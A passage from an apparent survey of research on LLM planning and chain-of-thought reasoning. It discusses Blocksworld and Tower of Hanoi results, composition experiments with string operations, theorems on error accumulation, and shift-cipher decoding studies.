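Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, give an example of exactly this from the Game of 24, in which the player has to combine four given numbers to make 24. After demonstrations with steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 5. It wrote that 5 + 5 = 10, that 10 × 2 = 20 and that 20 + 4 = 24. All three sums are correct. But the only number left after two steps was 1, and the 4 came from nowhere. A test of isolated operations would have given this model full marks. (A correct solution is 5 × 5 + 1 − 2.)

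Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution alone by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The models still failed when the task was long enough. Small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693.

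However, errors aren't independent. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. Accuracy can therefore fall faster than the formula predicts, and accuracy on an isolated question overstates accuracy in the middle of a long task. Larger models had the same problem. The effect was weaker in models that wrote a chain of thought before acting, and these models completed much longer tasks in one turn.

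These findings make accumulating error a plausible explanation for at least part of the decline in Blocksworld. They do not prove it is the whole explanation, because no one measured GPT-4's accuracy at each step of a long stack. A model that had learned a wrong rule that happens to work for short stacks would also fail on tall ones.

### Putting the algorithm in the prompt

A model given demonstrations has to work out the procedure from them. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) removed this difficulty by writing the algorithm into the prompt. They mainly studied reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, and ran each model 25 times at each size.

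The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs, one of which holds a pile of disks in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the pile to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short recursive algorithm solves the puzzle for *n* disks by moving the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the *n* − 1 disks back on top of it. Each transfer of *n* − 1 disks is a smaller version of the same problem. The solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

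The models were nearly perfect on small towers, but their accuracy collapsed to almost zero once there were about eight or nine disks. As they approached that point, they wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of tokens left. When they were also given the algorithm in pseudocode, they still failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because following an algorithm should take much less computation than devising one. They concluded that reasoning models are limited in their ability to carry out exact steps.

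A simpler explanation is that the models already knew the algorithm, which is taught in many programming courses. If so, including it in the prompt would not be expected to help, and the failure must lie in the execution. Shojaee and colleagues considered this objection and repeated the test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. Red and blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and the solver has to swap the two colours by sliding checkers forward or jumping them over a single checker of the other colour. Giving the models the algorithm did not help with this puzzle either.

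But the two algorithms aren't comparable. The pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi determines every move, while the pseudocode for Checker Jumping is a trial-and-error search that tries each possible move and backs up at dead ends. A model that follows it still has to explore wrong paths and keep track of them, which is close to what it would have done without help. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model can follow an unfamiliar procedure that specifies every step, so it doesn't rule out the explanation that the models already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm.

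The transformer that Qiu and colleagues built by hand can run any program in its prompt. But the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably run a few-line program for 255 moves, even with room for a chain of thought.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied immediately to *The Illusion of Thinking* with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and blamed most of the failures on the design of the experiments. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

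- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures.
- Long answers run into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Models sometimes broke off earlier and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long.
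- The models did well when they could answer in another form. Asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models were right nearly every time, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

The point about impossible puzzles is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their analysis of River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They reply that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

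Output limits explain less, since most models failed before nine disks, well short of the limit, as Lawsen acknowledges. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move came early, at around the fortieth or fiftieth of the 255 moves for eight disks. A model that merely cut its answer short would leave an incomplete list of legal moves. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token, to check whether unlucky random choices were to blame. It did slightly worse, failing completely at eight disks, where it had succeeded in 18.2% of attempts with random sampling. This rules out bad luck in sampling as the main cause, but not accumulating error, since the most probable token can also be wrong.

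The programs show that the models could state the algorithm, which is good evidence that they knew it. But Shojaee and colleagues were interested in whether models can execute the steps reliably, and the programs don't show that, because a computer would execute them. A student can likewise write down the rule for long division and still get a long division wrong.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove output limits as a factor, they asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution in instalments, with each prompt giving the current position of the disks and requesting only the next few moves. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth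 without making progress. Output limits therefore cannot fully explain the failures, although the instalments also make the task harder in one respect, because a model that starts in the middle has to work out from the position alone which part of the recursion it is in.

The River Crossing results were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger boat allows a simple routine that the model can repeat until everyone is across, while the smaller one leaves very few ways to get everyone across. A long solution is therefore not hard in itself, and a model can fail on a short puzzle because it doesn't find a plan and on a long one because it doesn't carry the plan out. Grouping both kinds of failure under "complexity"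 makes it hard to see what a better prompt could fix.

### Demonstrating a search

Demonstrations usually contain only the steps that worked, so a model that imitates them will follow one path even if it is wrong. This makes them poor examples for problems where the first idea often fails. Sel and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought prompting gives poor results because of such demonstrations, not because models are unable to plan. At the time, GPT-4 solved around 30% of problems in the standard Blocksworld benchmark, compared with about 78% for human participants, and chain-of-thought prompting hardly helped.

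Sel and colleagues' own method, AoT+, changes the demonstrations but not the model's weights. The demonstrations show a whole search, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions. They also restate the current position at regular intervals, because models often lost track of it during a search. The model can then read the position off instead of reconstructing it from a long list of actions. Sel and colleagues report that AoT+ exceeded the human score on Blocksworld without an outside program to check the moves.

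One experiment by Sel and colleagues suggests that examples like these don't teach the model a procedure. Earlier versions of their method used searches written by a person, with sensible guesses about which path to try next. The experiment replaced these with searches that a program had pieced together at random from one successful attempt and four failed ones, always ending with the steps that reached the goal. The random searches scored 70% on the Game of 24 and 54% on crosswords, compared with 71% and 52% for the human ones. The older method, which samples ten ordinary chains of thought and takes the most common answer, scored 9% on the Game of 24.

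A random search gives no useful guidance about where to look, so the models cannot have learned strategy from it. The demonstrations did show them how to try something, notice that it fails and go back. Sel and colleagues describe planning as a latent ability that the right prompt can activate, so their results are strong evidence that the 2024 Blocksworld scores were not the upper limit of those models, but weaker evidence that demonstrations can teach new procedures.

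Restating the position also fits the evidence on accumulating error. It shortens the distance between a fact and its use and, if the summary is correct, gives the model something reliable to work from. But the annotated plans of Stechly and colleagues also restated the position, and they helped GPT-4 very little. Restating the position is apparently not enough without a method for choosing the next action.

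### Planning by later models

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave a series of language models 360 new planning problems from eight domains, including Blocksworld, and later extended the comparison to models released in 2026. The models could not use tools and had one attempt at each problem. Each prompt contained a formal description of the problem, a checklist of common mistakes and two demonstrations from other domains. A program verified every plan. For comparison, they ran conventional planners, programs that search for plans, for up to 30 minutes per problem.

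| System | All 360 problems | 45 Blocksworld problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 34 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 29 |

These problems are much harder than the earlier ones. PlanBench, the usual planning benchmark for language models, has Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks, whereas Corrêa and colleagues used between 5 and 477. Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a correct plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator that has to deliver passengers to their floors. Language models can therefore now carry out hundreds of exact steps, though they need far more computing power than a conventional planner, which solves many of these problems in seconds on a single processor.

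The demonstrations cannot explain the rise from 0 to 205 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, because both models were given the same ones. The models differ in their weights, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's improvement mainly to its training for problems that require reasoning. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and then built the goal from scratch. Stechly and colleagues had spelled out this universal algorithm for GPT-4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used it with no solved Blocksworld problems in its prompt.

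Gemini 3.1 Pro may have seen many such problems in training. To find out how much familiarity helped, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name in the problems with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved 231 problems instead of 245, while GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none. In its chains of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro still regularly identified Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure alone. But it never identified the remaining four domains, and it lost only seven problems out of 141 in those. Memory of particular domains can explain some, but not most, of its performance.

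A single small demonstration can now be enough for some very long problems. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro one solved example with four blocks and six actions. In one series of tests, they asked it to find blocks buried in many different towers and combine them into a new one. It found the shortest possible plan for some problems with over 100 blocks in the new tower. Bohnet and colleagues describe its plans as almost always optimal, but this is hard to reconcile with their own count, which shows that it found a valid plan for about 58% of the problems in the series and an optimal one for only 21%.

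They also rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks or stacking. Gemini 3 Pro still found optimal plans, but it began to fail at around 90 target blocks and failed consistently above 150. When each tower contained two of the required blocks, the share of valid plans stayed at about 58%, but the plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. The model seems to use a very effective method when it can deal with the towers one at a time, and a cruder one otherwise.

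In successful attempts, Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 tokens for each step of the optimal plan, and this ratio stayed nearly constant as the problems grew. At that rate, the 38 actions for a twenty-block stack would take about 1,800 tokens. Failed attempts tended to be among the longest, which suggests that the model was running out of room or losing its place. The steady ratio is what one would expect if the model works through the problem one action at a time and uses the text to keep track of its position. As in the apple problem, the written steps give the model room to compute, but a four-block example can hardly have taught it to continue the procedure for hundreds of actions, so that ability must come largely from training.

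## Recombining learned steps in new tasks

Researchers who train their own models on artificial tasks know exactly which problems are new to the models, which outsiders don't know about Gemini 3 Pro. Two studies of this kind seem to contradict each other. In one, models failed almost completely when they had to combine familiar operations in a new way. In the other, a model trained only on single operations carried out chains of several. Both studies had the models write intermediate steps, so something else must explain the different results.

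### Two operations on a string of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built an environment called DataAlchemy, in which each problem is a string of letters followed by labels for the operations to apply. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. Shifting moves the first letter to the end. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on only these problems, writing out the intermediate string in every multi-step example.

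Rotating APPLE gives NCCYR, and shifting APPLE gives PPLEA. For "rotate, then shift", the chain of thought is NCCYR with a label for the remaining shift, and the answer is CCYRN. For "shift, then shift", the chain of thought is PPLEA, again with a label for the remaining shift, and the answer is PLEAP.

On pairs of operations from their training data, the models got the whole text right, steps and answer, in 100% of cases. On a new pair of familiar operations, they managed 0.01%. If one or both operations were new, they managed 0%. Zhao and colleagues also scored the steps and the answers separately:

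| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Steps right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the shift–shift test, the models did the first shift correctly and then applied the wrong operation. The training data help to explain this error, because every training problem that began with a shift continued with a rotation. A model could fit these examples by reading the label of the second operation or by always rotating after a shift, and the models behaved as if they had learned to always rotate. The rotate–rotate test has the same weakness, because every training problem that began with a rotation continued with a shift.

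Even the 0.01% is a coincidence. Rotating ANAN and shifting it both give NANA, so a model that picks the wrong operation still gets the right answer. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

The models in the last two rows had trained on a single pair, so the labels were the same in every problem and a model could ignore them without making a mistake. When the test reversed the order, the models still used the old one. Asked to shift APPLE and then rotate it, such a model writes NCCYR where it should write PPLEA. It still arrives at the correct answer, CCYRN, because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried reversal, where the order does matter. Shifting and then reversing APPLE gives AELPP, while reversing and then shifting it gives LPPAE. Models that had trained on one order got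 0% of the steps and 0% of the answers right on the other.

### Changes of length and format

Models trained only on four-letter strings solved every four-letter problem and none with two, three, five or six letters. When one of them had to rotate and then shift the five-letter string IGLLQ, it wrote TYY and then TYYV, which has four letters like the strings in its training. The correct steps are VTYYD and TYYDV. Models trained on only one number of operations also failed on problems with a different number. When Zhao and colleagues stopped padding every training text to the same size and grouped texts together instead, the model was exposed to a range of lengths and generalized better to new ones.

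They also tested changes of format by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more tokens, and insertions reduced it the most. Changes to the letters and operation labels had a much larger effect than changes elsewhere. But some of these edits alter the problem as well as its format. Deleting one P from APPL, for example, gives APL, a valid three-letter problem with a different answer. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both sensitivity to wording and the failure on new lengths.

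### A very small repair

Zhao and colleagues then trained the models further on a few examples of the missing operations. The models generalized quickly to the rest with a share of only about 0.015%, which is about 69 examples if the share is of all four-letter strings.

Zhao and colleagues call such further training a patch that slightly widens the range of problems the model is familiar with, without giving it an abstract ability to reason. But 69 examples cannot supply the answers for the hundreds of thousands of other strings, so the model must have generalized from them. In the shift–shift case, the most likely explanation is that the model could already shift any string and needed only to learn that the second label matters. Because the further training changed the model's weights, it doesn't show that the same 69 examples would have worked in a prompt.

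### Why the theorem does not prove failure

Zhao and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about the model's average loss on the test problems. Suppose the loss on any problem lies between 0 and *B*. With probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of *n* training examples,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*).

Here Δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of training and test problems, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of problems. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no problems in common.

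The inequality gives an upper bound on the loss, so a larger bound allows the model to do worse but does not force it to. When every test problem uses a new pair of operations, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible loss. Every model then satisfies the inequality, whether it solves all the new problems or none of them. Proving that the model must fail would require a lower bound on the loss.

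The paper's appendix contains a theorem that the chance of success falls exponentially as problems become more novel. But its proof assumes that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1. That is the point in dispute, so the evidence for brittleness has to come from the experiments.

### From single steps to long chains

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, asked when familiar steps are enough for an unfamiliar task. In their analysis, the same model carries out every step. It reads the current state, which is the most recent stretch of text, writes *k* new tokens, and uses the updated text as the next state. The model has learned the individual steps but has never seen the whole task. If the task takes *T* steps, they prove that

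final loss ≤ (*B* · *k* / log 2) × (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*_T),

where *B* is again the largest possible loss and *R*ᵢ is the model's average loss on step *i* when everything before it is correct. In words, the loss on the unseen task is at most a constant times the sum of the losses on its steps. The constant depends on how much the model writes per step but not on the number of steps.

The proof considers the first mistake. Before it, the model's text is identical to the correct text, so every step up to that point starts from a correct state. The model always picks the most probable token, so if it picks a wrong one, the right one had a probability of at most 1/2 and a loss of at least log 2. The average loss over the step's *k* tokens is then at least (log 2)/*k*. The first mistake can therefore rarely occur in a step with a small average loss. If each of nine steps takes 20 tokens and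 has an average loss of 0.001, the chance of at least one mistake is at most 9 × 20 × 0.001 / 0.693, or about 26%.

This is also an upper bound, which is enough here because if the sum is small, the model is certain to do well on the new task.

The guarantee depends on every state containing what the next step needs, and on the steps resembling those in training. When the steps differ from those in training, each *R*ᵢ becomes the loss on the training version plus a penalty *d*ᵢ. The penalty is the largest gap, for any model of the type considered, between its loss on the steps the task requires and its loss on the steps in training. If the gap is large, the guarantee disappears. Zhao and colleagues measure the distance between whole problems, which is as large as possible for any new combination of steps, whereas Liang and colleagues measure it between individual steps, so it can be zero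 even when the combination is new.

They tested the idea on strings of six Greek letters with five operations: reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling each letter, removing repeats, and moving the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on one of three training sets, each containing about 5,000 steps. The test problems had up to nine operations.

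| Training examples | Writes steps? | 3 operations | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| One operation | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three operations | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three operations | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Three or five operations | Yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three or five operations | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

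Models trained on single operations solved most three-step problems, and models trained on short chains solved most long ones. Models that answered without steps did far worse. The figures for the model trained on three-operation chains match those reported for prompts with one solved example. Without the example, that model still solved 82.5% of the seven-step problems, so most of the ability was in the weights.

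In another experiment, the models saw one of the five operations only on its own during training, never in a chain. They still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on which operation it was. If the test problems draw the five operations evenly, only about 13% of them leave out any given one, so the models must have used the operation correctly in many chains.

Liang and colleagues also removed the running record of the input and the remaining operations from the written steps. Average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems, but by only about one percentage point on three-step problems. The original question still lists the operations, so the model can presumably use it to work out which one comes next when the list is short.

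### What differs between the two studies

Pretraining can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Liang and colleagues started from a pretrained model, while Zhao and colleagues mostly trained theirs from scratch, but Zhao and colleagues got much the same results when they fine-tuned larger pretrained models.

In both studies, the written steps contain the current string and the operations still to do, so whether the state is explicit can't by itself explain the difference. In the shift–shift problem for APPLE, the correct state after the first shift is PPLEA with one shift remaining. The problem "rotate CCYRN, then shift" leads to the same state, and the models had trained on problems of that kind. A model that looked only at the state would have no trouble with the second step. But a transformer can also attend to the original question, where the pair of labels was new. For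 a model that uses both the question and the state, the second step differs from training, and the penalty *d*ᵢ applies.

The most important difference is probably whether the training data allowed shortcuts. Five operations can form 125 chains of three, and Liang and colleagues used 1,666 examples of such chains, or about 13 for each. Any operation could follow any other, so the only rule that worked was to perform the operation given by the next label. Zhao and colleagues used two operations at a time and at most three of the four possible pairs, which left shortcuts that worked perfectly in training but not on the test.

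The studies also differed in what was new at test time. Liang and colleagues usually tested chains of a new length, built from neighbouring operations that the model had already seen side by side, while Zhao and colleagues tested new pairs of neighbouring operations. The experiment with an operation that never appeared in a chain comes closest to connecting the two kinds of test, and its result supports recombination. A more direct test would give DataAlchemy many operations and leave out a few pairs, which would show whether variety alone removes the failure.

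### Do the results hold for larger models?

Zhao and colleagues partly addressed the concern that DataAlchemy's results from tiny models may not apply to large ones. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights from scratch, and all failed in similar ways. They also fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have 8 and 14 billion weights. Both were perfect on familiar pairs of operations. On new pairs of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% right and Qwen3-14B 0.01%, and both got 0% when an operation was new. Both were trained on problems with two operations and failed almost completely on problems with one or three.

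This is good evidence that size and pretraining don't prevent the failure, but weaker evidence about what large models do in ordinary use. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps with 128 examples per step, or about 3 million examples of one narrow kind of problem. With so much repetition, a large model can learn the same shortcut as a small one. The experiment also doesn't show how Qwen3-14B would have done with its original weights if a prompt had explained the two operations in words.

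Liang and colleagues found that a 4-billion-weight model of the same Qwen3 family recombined learned steps well, which again suggests that this ability depends on the training data and not on size. They also fine-tuned two models on mathematical problems and tested them on GSM8K, the set of word problems from the early prompting studies. Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.4% before fine-tuning, 79.2% after training on written solutions, and 19.4% after training on answers alone. Selecting training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer barely changed the results. But all the training problems came from a collection closely related to GSM8K, so this is a mild test of transfer.

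Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how new a test problem is for the largest models, because their training data are secret. Large models have also trained on far more varied material than three pairs of operations, and the planning results with scrambled names suggest that this variety helps. DataAlchemy shows that a model can write perfect steps for familiar problems without having learned a rule that covers unfamiliar ones, but it does not show how often this happens in models with broad training.

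### Why chaining familiar steps helps at all

A chain of thought can improve a model's answer even though it gives the model no new information about the world. One reason is that it lets the model do more computation before answering. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, found another reason in the structure of training data. Texts usually deal with a few closely related things at a time. An encyclopedia article on France names its capital, and the article on Paris describes the city's climate, but few texts describe "the climate of France's capital". A model that first writes "Paris" can use two connections it has learned well instead of one it has rarely seen. A later section covers whether a model can chain such facts without writing them down.

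In the simplest case, *A* influences *B* and *B* influences *C*, and the model has seen *A* with *B* and *B* with *C* but never *A* with *C*. It can still work out the connection by adding up the possible values of *B*:

P(*C* | *A*) = Σ P(*C* | *B*) · P(*B* | *A*), summed over the values of *B*.

Suppose each variable is on or off, and each has a 90% chance of matching the one before it. If *A* is on, then *C* is on with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that estimates *C* directly from *A* has no data on the pair and can do little better than guess 0.5. Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for a chain of this kind and an idealized learner, going through the intermediate variables always gives a less biased estimate than going directly.

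They then trained small transformers on networks of 100 variables. Each training sample showed only a small neighbourhood of the network, and some pairs of variables never appeared together. The models estimated the probabilities for these pairs much better when they first generated values for other variables. They could choose the variables themselves and did almost as well as with the ideal ones, but irrelevant variables didn't help. (The estimates were averages over ten runs, because a single run commits to one value of each intermediate variable and can be misleading.)

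Two comparisons support the explanation. When each sample showed nearly all the variables, intermediate steps brought no substantial benefit. When the samples grouped variables without regard to which ones influenced each other, the models did not learn reliable connections, so they had nothing useful to chain together. For pairs that appeared together in local samples, the models' direct answers were already close to perfect.

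The model that combined local data with written steps also learned more efficiently. A model that trained on complete samples and answered directly needed more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy, even though its samples included the pairs in question. The worlds were simple and artificial, and the models received no worked examples, so the results apply most directly to prompts such as "let's think step by step". They fit well with the theorem of Liang and colleagues, which also concerns new problems made of familiar, overlapping steps.

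### How errors grow along the chain

The same chaining that makes new tasks possible also exposes the model to more mistakes. The formula used earlier for block-stacking plans gives the size of the risk. With 50 independent steps and a 1% error rate per step, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.605 = 0.395,

or about 40%. Simply adding up the error rates would give 50%, which is the kind of ceiling that the theorem of Liang and colleagues provides. To keep failures below 5% over 50 steps, the model would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step. Liang and colleagues constructed a task in which any single mistake makes the final answer wrong, so no general proof can avoid this growth.

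In their experiments, accuracy fell faster than the formula predicts. The model trained on single operations solved 91.8% of three-step problems, which corresponds to 97.2% accuracy per step. At that rate it should have solved 77% of nine-step problems, but it solved 22%. The steps in long problems must therefore have been harder for it, plausibly because the states in a nine-step problem contain long lists of remaining operations, which never appeared in its training, and because repeated doubling can make the strings much longer. Training on chains of three and five operations reduced the decline, probably because it made such states more familiar.

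In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects. They treat a chain of thought as a series of questions, each of which depends on earlier answers. For 7 × 26, the questions and answers are 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. A model that has learned only small multiplications, multiplication by 10 and addition can solve the problem this way, even if it has never seen a one-digit number multiplied by a two-digit one.

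They prove that the model's average error is at most the sum of two parts. The first is its error on the last question when all the earlier answers are correct. Working in steps can reduce this part, because the last question can be a familiar one like 140 + 42 even if the original problem was not. The second part comes from reaching the wrong last question. For example, if the model writes 7 × 2 = 15, it then gets 150, adds 42 correctly and answers 192. The error of 1 becomes an error of 10 because the next step multiplies it.

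How much an early error matters depends on how strongly it affects later steps. Zhang and colleagues use *φ* for the most that a change in a question can change the model's answer, relative to the size of the change, and *δ* for the most that changes in the earlier questions and answers can change the next question. In the simplest case, the error after *K* steps is at most proportional to

1 + *φδ* + (*φδ*)² + … + (*φδ*)^(K−2).

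For 11 steps, this sum is just under 2 if *φδ* is 0.5, 10 if it is 1, and 1,023 if it is 2. Errors can thus stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially. If *φ* is below 1 and *δ* is above 1, they can grow exponentially even when *φδ* is small. Without a limit on how strongly one step affects the next, there is no guarantee, even for a model whose every answer is almost right.

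These are worst cases, and Zhang and colleagues prove that some tasks reach them. The theory assumes a fixed number of steps, no randomness in the model's output and a given way of breaking the problem down. A reasoning model chooses its own steps and can go back to check them, so it may correct an early mistake. *φ* and *δ* would also be hard to measure for ordinary text, where changing one word can preserve the meaning or reverse it. The theory explains why long chains behave differently from task to task, but it doesn't predict a particular model's accuracy.

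### Shift ciphers

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, studied recombination in large models that they had not trained. They used shift ciphers, which move every letter of a word a fixed number of places along the alphabet. DataAlchemy's rotation is a shift cipher with a shift of 13. To decode a word, the model only has to repeat one simple operation for each letter. The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on seven-letter strings with all 25 possible shifts.

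With direct prompting, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. With a demonstration that decoded a word letter by letter, it averaged 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. The 32% average is consistent with few errors per letter, since a model that decodes each letter correctly 85% of the time will get all seven right in only 32% of cases.

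Prabhakar and colleagues identified three influences on accuracy, and the other two models showed similar trends:

- **The number of hidden operations.** Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. A shift of 25 is easy to decode by moving one place forward instead of 25 places back. GPT-4 apparently used both directions and sometimes mixed them up.
- **Familiarity.** A shift of 13 should be the hardest, since it is equally far in both directions, but accuracy jumped there. Internet forums often use this cipher to hide spoilers, so it is by far the most common one in online text.
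- **The probability of the answer.** GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the decoded string was. It did best on ordinary words such as "mariner" and worst on nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

The procedure is the same for "mariner" and "xcbrouw", so a model that followed it would do equally well on both. Sometimes GPT-4's final answer did not match its steps. For example, if the steps give S, T, A and Z, a model may answer STAY because that is a word. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 gave the right answer after wrong steps in 34 out of 100 cases when the answer was probable. When the answer was improbable, it did this only once, and in 14 cases it gave a wrong answer after right steps.

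GPT-4 could decode nonsense strings that it had almost certainly never seen, which requires recombining learned steps rather than pure memorization. But it did not apply the rule exactly, because its knowledge of likely words and common ciphers also affected the result. That knowledge can correct slips in the steps, though it lowers accuracy when the right answer is unlikely.

The written letters were nevertheless essential. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk instead of each decoded letter, its accuracy dropped to about the level of direct prompting. Asking it to think of the correct letter without writing it down did not help either.

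## Why extra tokens help even when their content is wrong or empty

Extra text can help a model in several ways, and not all of them depend on what the text contains. Some newer models answer more questions correctly after a row of meaningless dots, and small models trained to solve mazes did about as well, or better, when the search they wrote out belonged to a different maze. But GPT-4's accuracy dropped when it had to write asterisks instead of steps, which suggests that content can matter too.

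### How written tokens lengthen a computation

A forward pass can carry out only as many successive operations as its layers allow, because nothing travels back down during the pass. Writing a token gets around this limit, because the software feeds the token back in at the bottom layer. In a model with 96 layers, a 200-token chain of thought therefore allows up to 200 × 96 = 19,200 successive layers of computation. However, only one token returns to the bottom layer each time, so little information is carried back.

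A model might have to read a long list of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row, such as "swap the first and third cups", and give the final order. If it writes down the order after every instruction, each step only combines the latest order with one instruction. If it has to answer at once, it must combine the whole list within its layers.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies the shell game under its mathematical name, composing permutations. No transformer with a fixed number of layers that stores every number in a fixed number of bits can solve the problem for instruction lists of every length without writing any tokens first. But with *T* written tokens, some transformer of this kind can compute anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can, provided that the vectors representing tokens grow slightly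 with the length of the input. For the shell game, the number of tokens needed is proportional to the number of instructions.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, let the precision grow slowly with the length of the text. They asked how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing when the input has *n* tokens:

- With about log *n* steps, it gains very little.
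- With a number of steps proportional to *n*, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The shell game needs 120 states, one for each order of the cups.
- With a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of *n*, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of *n*.

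The positive results assume an idealized form of attention. The claim that a transformer cannot simulate all finite-state machines without written steps depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

The theorems on the limits of direct answers apply to lists of unlimited length. A network can merge neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 rearrangements, and a 96-layer model may well have room for ten rounds. The theorems therefore don't give a list length at which a real model has to start writing before it answers.

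Like the proof of Qiu and colleagues, these results show only that suitable weights exist. Li and colleagues trained transformers on large amounts of synthetic data to see what training finds. On permutations and two other serial tasks (squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a logic circuit), networks that answered at once needed many layers or failed, while networks that wrote out steps needed only a few layers. However, a single layer was enough in practice to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s without writing out steps, although no transformer of this kind can do so at every length.

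### What a row of dots can add

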